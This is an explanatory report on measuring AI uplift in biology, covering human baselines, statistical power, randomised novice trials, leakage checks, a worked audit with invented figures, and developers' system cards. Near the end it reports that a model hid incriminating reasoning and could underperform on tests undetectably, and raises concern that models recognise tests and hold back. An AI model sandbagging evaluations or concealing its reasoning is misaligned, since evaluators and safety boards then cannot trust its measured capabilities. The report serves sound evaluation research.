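These intervals are rough for so few questions. An exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if, for each question that only one solver got right, either solver was equally likely to be the one who got it right. That probability is 0.4% for the first pattern and about 6% for the second. The same two totals can therefore be strong or borderline evidence, so evaluators should publish results for each question.

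Smaller gaps need many more questions. Let *d* be the share of questions that only one of the two solvers gets right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about:

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / 0.10²

| Share that only one solver gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 157 |
| 30% | 236 |
| 50% | 393 |

The full Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, enough to detect a 10-point gap if *d* is about 35% or less. With only its 107 text questions and a *d* of 30%, the smallest detectable gap would be about 15 points. Measuring an excess drop takes roughly twice as many questions, because it combines the uncertainty of two gaps, one for each version.

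Adding questions does not make up for having too few people. The calculation treats "people" as a single solver, but another group of virologists might solve different questions. The nine experts who attempted the robot task in ABC-Bench averaged 0.20, with a 95% interval of about zero to 0.4.

### Tasks that are too long or hard for unaided people

Human baselines become expensive as tasks get longer. ABC-Bench paid $40 an hour to people who used the full five hours. At that rate, one 25-hour attempt would cost $1,000, and ten people each attempting 20 such tasks would cost $200,000.

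Evaluators often skip much cheaper human baselines. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) estimates that having one person attempt each of its 110 web tasks, at three hours per task and $15 an hour, would have cost $4,950 before platform fees, but it did not report a controlled human baseline.

Researchers estimate human completion times when they haven't measured them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's human times were more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones. This is partly why the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a wide range, from 5 to 66 hours.

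*ProgramBench* tests whether agents can rebuild programs from their behaviour and documentation. It shows what can go wrong when nobody has checked that people can do the tasks. Its 200 programs range from small utilities to the database system SQLite. Each task has a six-hour limit, according to Vetto, and an agent solves it only if its program passes every hidden test. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), every leading model scored 0% at launch, and GPT 5.5 solved the first task a week later.

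*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some hidden tests check behaviour that a solver could not reasonably discover. For example, the tests for seqtk, a program that analyses biological sequences, cover two commands that the material given to the agent does not mention. A commenter asked how people would do, since a score of zero for models means little if people would also score zero.

The original program passes all the tests that count, which proves that a solution exists but not that anyone could find it from the material provided. A full human baseline would be of little use here, because hardly anyone could rebuild SQLite in six hours. For a human solvability check, though, programmers could spend only an hour or two exploring seqtk and listing what it does. If none of them found the two commands, the evaluator would have good reason to drop those tests.

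One proposal for long tasks is to let people use the latest AI models. If a person with AI help completes a task, the task is possible. But the result is not an unaided baseline, and it depends on the assistant, so it goes out of date as quickly as the models do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to speed up a program with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight.

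Letting human solvers use AI also changes what a comparison with models means. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR let people use language models on some of its tasks. Those people would have finished faster than unaided people, which makes the tasks look shorter and the tested models less capable. AI help is a more serious problem for leakage checks, because an assistant that has seen the test can pass the answers on to the person, whose success would then wrongly suggest that the altered task is still solvable.

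*TasteVal* had an AI model write the code for everyone, since it was not meant to measure coding. People had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI. This saves time while preserving the comparison, as long as the evaluator can separate coding from the skills being measured.

Another option is to have AI models look for faults in the tasks and ask people to judge the faults they flag. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) combined a human-supervised AI review of SWE-Bench Pro with a separate human review, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. People can cover more tasks this way, but if they look only at what the AI reviewers flag, they will miss any faults the AI reviewers missed.

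*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by doing without a trusted answer key. One model writes a mathematics question and another answers it. The first model can then claim that the answer contains a specific error, such as a step that does not follow, but it must supply evidence that someone can check without understanding the whole solution. Other models judge the claim, and if those models disagree, people decide. The answer counts as correct unless a claim against it is upheld.

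Marro and colleagues acknowledge that surviving criticism does not prove an answer right, because every critic may have missed a mistake. The method also produces no human score, so it cannot supply a baseline or an excess drop. It works best where errors are easy to demonstrate, as in mathematics, where a counterexample can refute a claim in a few lines. Finding a mistake in a laboratory plan may take an experiment.

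A similar check could still help with altered biology questions. A model could show that a stripped question no longer has a single answer by describing two laboratory situations that both fit the remaining text but have different correct answers. A virologist would only have to confirm that both situations are realistic and fit the text. They could do this even if remembering the original question made it hard for them to judge whether the stripped version was solvable. But if the model fails to find two such situations, the question may still have more than one answer.

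## What uplift trials add

An uplift trial compares two randomly assigned groups of people, whereas a human baseline compares people with a model. The trial comes closer to what policymakers need to know. The control group can use the internet but not AI, and the treatment group can use both. Everyone gets the same tasks and time limits, and graders should not know which group produced the results.

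Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability, motivation and prior knowledge, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the AI. Blind marking prevents the markers' expectations from affecting the scores. But participants always know whether they have AI, and people who know they don't have it may give up sooner.

### What the control group measures

The control group's score shows how much of a task people can already do from public sources. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found two very different control scores in one trial. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices with only the internet answered 5.1% of questions correctly, close to what guessing would give. The test's makers wanted questions that people could not look up, and they seem to have succeeded for novices.

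On Long-Form Virology, a design task lasting up to 13 hours, the control group scored 58.2% and the group with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All participants had received the key scientific paper for the task. Scale AI, the data company that ran the trial with SecureBio, thinks this probably reduced the benefit of having AI. A model could do well on such a task while giving an attacker little beyond what the paper already provides.

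An expert baseline shows how hard a question is for specialists, but not whether a patient novice with a search engine could answer it.

Keeping a control group free of AI now takes some effort, because search engines show AI-written summaries by default. Evaluators could give the control group an older model instead, as METR did when it compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6. That design measures how much more the new model helps than the old one, but not how much either helps beyond public sources.

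### A trial with novices on biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of questions over two months. They had AI for every other task, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds, could program in Python, and usually did one long programming task each. Only this second part was a randomised trial in the strict sense, because the researchers assigned these participants to groups at random.

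The ten tasks came from eight benchmark suites. Three of the tasks were the ABC-Bench tasks that Liu and colleagues had given to biologists. The question sets included the VCT, LAB-Bench (a public test of practical biology research skills) and Humanity's Last Exam (a public collection of very hard questions from many fields). The treatment group could consult several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

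| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench fragment design | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The group with AI did better on seven of the eight suites, with Long-Form Virology the exception. Overall, after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

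odds ratio = (0.17 / 0.83) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 3.9

The small difference from 4.16 comes from rounding. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The gap between the increase in accuracy and the increase in odds widens as scores rise. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, accuracy rose about fourfold and the odds about sixfold.

Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four suites that had expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the VCT, and 41.3% against 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher on a similar test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the time limits favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30. With 90 minutes, the experts might well have closed the five-point gap on the VCT.

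The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who could consult several models. The average model is a fairer comparison, because the novices could not know in advance which model would do best. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average model scored 41.1%, almost exactly the same as the novices with AI.

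Novices also had trouble judging the answers they got. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%. The control group was even more overconfident, averaging about 35% at the same stated confidence. Such overconfidence may lose someone only a few points on a written test, but in a laboratory it could lead to weeks of work on a wrong plan.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. That figure counts everyone whose written notes gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than direct answers from each person. It may also be out of date. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) used AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity evaluations, and nearly every model refused at some point.

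The trial's main weakness is that the same ten people produced the results for six of the eight suites. Alternating the conditions controls for each person's ability, but ten other people might have been better or worse at using AI.

### Leaked questions inside a trial

An uplift trial that takes its tasks from a benchmark is also exposed to any leaks of the benchmark's questions. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early but continued with LAB-Bench, where fewer questions could be found, and asked participants not to look at the answers.

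Humanity's Last Exam was also where novices with AI most clearly beat the models working alone. They scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model and 10.7% for the average one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model especially helps on open-ended questions. Leaked answers could also explain the lead, since the novices could search the web and the models apparently could not. The trial used only 18 of these questions. Five right answers would give 27.8%, so one or two leaked answers would account for the whole lead over the best model.

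How leaked answers affect measured uplift depends on where they leaked. Answers on the web are available to both groups and may raise the control group's score, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. Answers in the model's training data help only the treatment group, so they make the AI look more useful.

Giving both groups a mixture of original and altered questions would help to detect either problem. With disguised versions, the evaluator compares the uplift on the originals with the uplift on the disguised copies:

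change in uplift = (treatment − control, originals) − (treatment − control, disguised)

Suppose the treatment group scores 40% on the originals and 25% on the disguised copies, while the control group scores 10% and 8%. Uplift falls from 30 points to 17, so up to 13 points of it may have depended on the familiar wording. The excess drop is calculated the same way, with the model in place of the treatment group and unaided people in place of the control group.

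If the answers had been on the web, the control group might have scored 30% on the originals and 8% on the disguised copies. Uplift would then have risen from 10 points to 17. The evaluator should therefore report each group's scores as well as the change in uplift.

Stripped versions of the questions allow a simpler check, because neither group should beat chance once the information needed for the answer is gone. If only the treatment group beats chance, the models are supplying something the question does not contain. If both groups do, the answer may be online or the answer options may give it away.

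The control group scored only 5.1% on the VCT, which leaves these checks almost no room to detect a fall. The trial with respelled language puzzles had the same problem. Measuring a change in uplift also takes about four times as many answers as measuring uplift with the same precision, because the evaluator has to split the participants' answers into four groups and combine the uncertainty of all four scores. A cheaper first step is to run the models alone on altered versions of the questions before the trial and drop any questions that look suspicious.

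### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A laboratory task has no answer key that could leak, because the participant has to produce living cells or a piece of DNA that passes a measurement. A model that reproduces a published method from its training data gives the kind of help the trial is meant to study.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.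 The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters cannot explain the results.

Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Everyone had the same four-hour introduction to AI before being assigned to a group. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the people who measured the samples could not tell who had used AI.

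| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.60) |

The two intervals for growing cells are approximate and were calculated from the published counts. The last row leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Excluding them weakens the comparison, because people may leave the two groups for different reasons.

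More than half of the control group managed to grow cells using websites and videos. Researchers had assumed that beginners would find this hard, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor.

On the core sequence, AI made no detectable difference, but the interval runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times the control group's success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

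The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of test, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

Other measures favoured the AI group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. The AI group also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Using a statistical model of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing that success rates were low, so it is weaker evidence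 than the measure they had registered in advance. The estimate still makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have analyzed one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

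The result surprised people who had seen the benchmark scores. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. According to one trial author's reflections, published by METR (2026), several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### What the transcripts showed

Some readers took the result as proof that novices lacked hands-on skill, while others thought the models had not been good enough. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people in the AI group had gone wrong.

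They focused on molecular cloning. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A solver can make both choices on a computer, so a model ought to help with this step.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt, far fewer had chosen correctly. The original count had made it seem that most of the 56 failed at the lab work, because only 12 produced the right result.

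| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Produced the right result | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 12 of 29 (41%), compared with 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count. Because the group was so small, the 95% range for the 41% is roughly 26% to 59%. About half of the people who requested materials failed because of choices they made on a computer, and a little over half of the rest failed at the laboratory work.

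Lack of hands-on skill and bad planning were thus barriers of about the same size. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noted that models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so they did not attribute the result to hands-on skill alone. The new analysis better estimates how many people went wrong at that step. It does not show how often wrong choices came from bad advice rather than from participants ignoring good advice or leaving out information the model needed.

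The recount also covers only the AI group. In the original analysis, both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, although that count had the same flaw. If the control group made as many wrong choices, the models failed to help with a step that required no laboratory skill, but they did not make people worse at it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models on the same points and found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and coped much better with poorly written prompts, which novices are likely to write. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find more uplift, which is plausible. However, only a new trial could show whether novices would follow the better answers to the old prompts and do the laboratory work correctly.

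Reusing novices' prompts in this way is a useful compromise between a benchmark and a trial. It is easy to repeat with each new model, and it tests whether the model can help someone who does not know which details to mention. Leakage can also affect the results, because the article by Rodriguez and colleagues gives the correct choices for the cloning task and a future model might reproduce them from its training data.

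### Why benchmark scores and laboratory results differ

The two trials used models of the same generation, so differences between models are unlikely to explain why only one found a large benefit. By mid-2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialities. Novices with access to o3 and similar models got about five times as many VCT questions right as novices without AI. But in the laboratory, people with such models completed the core tasks no more often than people without them.

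One likely reason is that experts wrote the benchmark questions, whereas novices in a laboratory have to write their own. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or to think of a useful follow-up question. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial avoided part of this problem because they could paste an expert's question into the model.

A long task also gives mistakes more chances to matter. If the stages are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of passing each one:

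P(finish) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Suppose a project has two stages, planning and laboratory work, and a novice has a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work. If AI raises the chance of planning correctly from 20% to 80%, the chance of finishing the project rises from 2% to 8%. If novices could already plan correctly 80% of the time using public sources, even a perfect planner would raise the chance of finishing only from 8% to 10%. A model could get the same high score on a planning benchmark in both cases, so the evaluator needs a control group without AI to know which case applies.

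Benchmarks omit some stages entirely. Ho and Berg discuss two that sceptics consider decisive: physical skill, which people learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not usually consider it much more important than other obstacles. The Active Site results partly support them, since many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher. But the trial provided the laboratory and materials, so it could not test how much access to them matters.

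The trial results may therefore overstate what a novice could achieve in the real world. Ho and Berg say a trial might also understate it, because a real attacker could take far longer than eight weeks and would probably be more determined than a paid participant. METR adds that participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers could take months to build tools that make it more useful.

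Turner's review addresses the same gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. A trial narrows that gap more than a benchmark does, but it still measures how particular people performed on safe substitute tasks. The Active Site result applies to beginners, and METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the goal is a new design rather than an established procedure.

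### What benchmarks do better

Ho and Berg value benchmarks because they are the only biological risk tests that readers can easily compare across companies and over time. An evaluator can run the same questions on a new model within days. The Active Site trial occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four leading models came out during the period it covered. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session, when the models used in the trial were well behind the best available.

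Findings about language models also go out of date quickly. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a Stanford study that retested 50 widely cited claims on 20 models. Most of the claims had stopped being true or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. The claims covered many subjects and did not come from uplift trials, so the study does not show how quickly trial results go out of date. But a finding that novices gained little from a model's advice could easily stop being true when the advice improves.

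Cost may be less of an obstacle to uplift trials than it seems. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million to develop the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. These costs differ much less than SecureBio's general estimates suggest. An evaluator can reuse a benchmark on later models at little extra cost, but METR points out that models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out danger. METR thinks the main obstacle to running more trials is finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a large study.

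A benchmark can stay useful for longer if some of its questions remain hard. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many biology questions no longer distinguished between models, but a harder group still did. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that they expect to matter for real-world risk. A trial is still needed to test whether success on those tasks leads to success in a laboratory.

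METR proposes that companies keep testing every model on benchmarks while researchers run an uplift trial about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Ho and Berg had suggested a similar interval. The first few trials would not be enough to convert a score into an amount of uplift, because each covers only one generation of models and one kind of user. Several trials with the same tasks and similar participants could show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores.

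The proposal also depends on developers being able to respond to a trial's results. If a trial finds a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

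## The whole check run on one evaluation

An evaluator can combine the checks in the previous sections into one audit. In the example below, all the numbers are invented. A model scores 80% on a 200-question virology test with four options per question, and the evaluator wants to know what that score means. By the end of the audit, the evaluator has these results:

| Version of the test | Model | Experts |
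|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 60% |
| Options only | 55% | 30% |
| Disguised | 70% | 57% |

### Preparing the altered versions

The evaluator starts by writing down the skill the test is meant to measure. Here, that skill is working out from a written description why a virology experiment failed. It includes knowing how a virus behaves, but not remembering the question.

The options-only version takes no effort to make, but the disguised version takes much more. Suppose an original question describes a graduate student whose cells died after the incubator ran out of carbon dioxide over a weekend. The disguised copy can change the student to a technician and the weekend to a public holiday. It has to keep the type of cell, the gas and the length of time without it, because changing any of those could change the answer.

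The writers also reword the options, since a model that had memorised the right answer would otherwise recognise it. They keep the longest option the longest, so that any cue from length is the same in both versions, and they move the right answer to a different letter.

Three virologists who have not seen the originals then work through each disguised question independently and explain their answers. Another three do the same for the originals. Suppose the first group cannot agree on the intended answer to 24 of the disguised questions. The writers repair those questions, and new reviewers approve them.

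Thirty other virologists supply the scores by each answering 60 different questions, 20 in each version. The evaluator assigns the versions at random within each speciality. This gives 600 answers per version, or three for every question. At ten minutes for a full question and two for an options-only one, the work takes about 220 hours. At the $40 an hour that ABC-Bench paid, it would cost $8,800, plus the reviewers' time. Specialists may well charge more, but this is still a small fraction of what WMDP cost to write.

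The model answers each question in a new session. If possible, the evaluator uses a version of the model without safeguards, like the one OpenAI gave SecureBio for its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. In this example, the developer does not provide one, so the model is likely to refuse some questions.

### Comparing the scores with chance and with people

The model's 55% on the options alone is far too high to be luck, while the experts' 30% is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. To turn these scores into numbers of questions, suppose that a solver can tell the right answer from the options on a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest:

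score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 25%

For the model, *k* is 40%, or about 80 questions. For the experts, it is about 7%, or 13 questions. These figures are rough because a solver who can rule out one or two options is neither certain nor guessing at random. But the gap is large and puts many questions in case C, where the model succeeds and people fail. The model may have found a shortcut, memorised the options or worked out the missing question. A quick test is to calculate the score from always choosing the longest option.

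The disguised version gives an excess drop of:

(80 − 70) − (60 − 57) = 7 points

To judge whether this differs from zero, the evaluator needs the results for individual questions. Suppose the model solved 30 questions only in the original version and 10 only in the disguised one. The paired formula used earlier for comparing people and models gives the model's 10-point fall a standard error of 3.1 points. The experts' 3-point fall has a standard error of about 2.8 points, treating their answers as independent. Together:

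√(3.1² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.2 points

The 95% interval for the excess drop therefore runs from about −1 to 15 points. The disguise may have lowered the model's score no more than it lowered people's scores, or it may have removed a large benefit the model got from familiar wording. Quadrupling the number of experts would narrow the interval only to about 0 to 14, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the model's results. Running the model several times on each question would cheaply reduce some of that uncertainty.

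### Rescoring the test

Next, the evaluator drops the questions that can be answered from the options alone. It is better to use other models to identify these questions and then check the tested model on the rest. Using the tested model's own options-only answers would also drop questions it had guessed correctly, which would push its options-only score on the remaining questions below its true level. Suppose the evaluator drops 80 questions, and the tested model gets 31 of the other 120 right from the options alone. That is 26%, about what guessing would give, so the selection seems to have worked.

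| Questions | Model | Experts | Model's lead (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200, original | 80% | 60% | 20 points (13 to 27) |
| Remaining 120, original | 72% | 58% | 14 points (4 to 23) |
| Remaining 120, disguised | 64% | 55% | 9 points (−1 to 19) |

The lead has fallen by more than half, and the last interval includes zero. The model still does far better than chance on questions whose options don't hint at the answer, in wording it has not seen before. Its 64% score may understate its knowledge of virology, since it could have used that knowledge to answer some of the 80 dropped questions.

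### Reading the answers that changed

The evaluator then reads the transcripts for the 30 questions that the model solved only in the original version. Suppose the model refused six questions and four others have faults that the reviewers missed. In seven of the remaining 20, the model picked the letter that had been right in the original. A solver choosing at random among the three wrong letters would do the same about seven times in 20, so this result alone does not suggest that the model memorised the answer key.

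The evaluator should also read the answers to the ten questions the model got wrong in the original version and right in the disguised one. If two of those were refusals of the original, the evaluator should drop 12 questions in all. The model then scores 80% on the originals and 73% on the disguised versions. If the experts' fall is still 3 points, the excess drop shrinks from 7 points to about 3. Correcting only the first group would have shrunk it to about 2, because every correction would have reduced the model's drop.

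Clean-looking transcripts are not strong evidence that a model reasoned honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. It could also underperform on tests without detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

### What to tell a safety board

The evaluator could reasonably write:

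> The model is probably at least as good as virologists at answering written troubleshooting questions. The full test exaggerates its lead, because the model can answer about 40% of the questions without reading them. We found no clear sign that it had memorised the test, but we cannot rule this out.

If the company's rule is to add safeguards once a model reaches the expert average, the audit gives no reason to remove them. The model still scores above that average on the most demanding version of the test, and the lower end of the interval is only one point below the average.

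The results would not justify telling the board that the model cheated. Inferring a missing question from its answer options is unintended, but it may require considerable knowledge of virology. The results also would not justify saying that a novice with the model could fix a failed experiment, since everyone in the audit was an expert and nobody did any lab work.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

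A report that follows STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, could include most of this audit. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society and arranged the standard as a checklist in six groups.

The details of the 30 virologists and their working conditions would go in group 5, which covers human baselines. The options-only and disguised scores would go in group 4, under the item for "results from ablations/alternative testing conditions". But a developer could also satisfy that item by reporting scores with and without web search.

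No item in STREAM's summary checklist mentions contamination, leakage or shortcuts. The closest item covers how the test's makers created the marking criteria and checked their quality. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM is a standard for the reporting and not for the evaluation itself, so a thorough report on a badly leaked test could meet it. Asking developers to report an options-only score for every multiple-choice test, next to the score from guessing, would partly fill this gap and would take almost no extra work.

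Two other items would discourage evaluators from explaining results away. The first is which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The second is what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer recorded this before testing.

The standard also addresses undisclosed changes to tests. For o3, OpenAI converted the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow them without good documentation. A human score from the multiple-choice version would also no longer be a fair comparison for a model's score on the open-ended version.

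### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests relevant to its High and Critical thresholds in biology, and places GPT-6.2 Astra at High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly from the previous model, and worries that the model may recognise tests and hold back. Measuring the excess drop would not reveal this if the model held back equally on both versions of a test.

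In Bio-Probe, an exploratory test, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Turner reported that the test's 21 results are unpublished, which protects it unusually well against leakage. The model may still have read earlier papers from the same laboratories.

Unpublished results can still be predictable for the wrong reasons. Scientists tend to test hypotheses they expect to be right. A common way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If the experiments supported 15 of the 21 hypotheses, a forecaster who read none of them would score 0.25 by answering 50% every time and 0.20 by answering 71% every time. A scientist who already knows the result may also describe the experiment in a way that hints at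 it.

The checks from the audit would work here with small changes. OpenAI could give the model the hypothesis without the experimental background and ask other specialists to make the same forecasts. Turner's summary doesn't mention an altered version or a human comparison.

The test is also very small, and OpenAI reasonably calls it exploratory. If a model called 14 of 21 results correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 45% to 83%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Several results from the same academic may also be related, which would widen the interval.

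Other new tests in the system card have different gaps. Sequitur Research had the model run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI says there is not yet a threshold for a concerning result. In another exercise, two leading pandemic scientists tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards and concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. No answer key could have leaked in that exercise, but the findings are secret for good reason, so readers must rely on the two scientists' judgment.

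### SecureBio's assessment and Meta's report

SecureBio discloses more of the information needed for the audit. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra gives an expert baseline of 21.6% for the Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio ran each model at least ten times. It also tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the test's second edition, which is designed to resist shortcuts, and the model scored about the same as on the first.

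The second edition is strictly an altered version only if its questions match those in the first, but a similar calculation is possible if experts have taken both. Suppose the experts scored 21.6% on the first edition and 30% on the second. The new questions would then be easier for people, and the model's unchanged score would amount to an excess drop of about 8 points. If the experts' score were also unchanged, the excess drop would be zero, and the evidence that the model doesn't rely on shortcuts would be much stronger.

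Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* covers a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose weights anyone can download. The report gives WMDP scores, including 78.1% on the biology questions, but no human baseline. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on those questions, so 78.1% is weaker evidence of biology knowledge than it appears.

Meta mainly uses the scores to argue that its model adds no risk beyond three open models that are already available. Shortcuts matter less for this argument if all four models use them equally. Leakage could matter more. If the other three had trained on WMDP and Meta's model had not, Meta's model would look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

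WMDP also barely separates the stronger models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% on the biology questions and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3%, but on the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.3% and 40.7% respectively. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but a reader with only the WMDP scores would think the models were equally capable in biology.

For the virology test, Meta does give an expert score, 22.0%, and describes its model's 23.8% as roughly on par with it. The report's table shows the expert score as "± 0.0", which implies no uncertainty, although the score came from a limited number of people. Meta used only 101 text questions, but 22.0% is close to the published expert average for the full test, which includes images, so the two scores may cover different questions. The effect is probably small here, but STREAM asks developers to explain such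 differences.

Meta also tried six sets of instructions on the same virology questions, and its model's score ranged from 20.2% to 24.0%. This shows how much the prompt matters, but it doesn't test altered questions. The report's closest equivalent to altered questions is in cybersecurity, where Meta built 12 private hacking challenges as templates that can each produce many variants with different memory layouts. A memorised solution that relied on fixed memory addresses would fail on a new variant. Meta reports how many challenges each model solved, but does not compare results across variants.

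| Test | Human baseline | Altered version | Protection against leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe, as described by Turner | None mentioned | None mentioned | Unpublished results |
| Virology test, SecureBio | Experts, 21.6% | Second edition built to resist shortcuts | Private questions |
| Virology test, Meta | Experts, 22.0% | Instructions varied, questions unchanged | Private questions |
| WMDP biology, Meta | None | None | None, questions public since 2024 |
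| Hacking challenges, Meta | None | Variants possible, not compared | Private challenges |

None of these rows includes people's scores on an altered version, which are needed to calculate the excess drop. Anthropic's design task with Dyno Therapeutics has two of the other things the check needs, unpublished sequences and the scores of 57 skilled people.

### What private tests leave open

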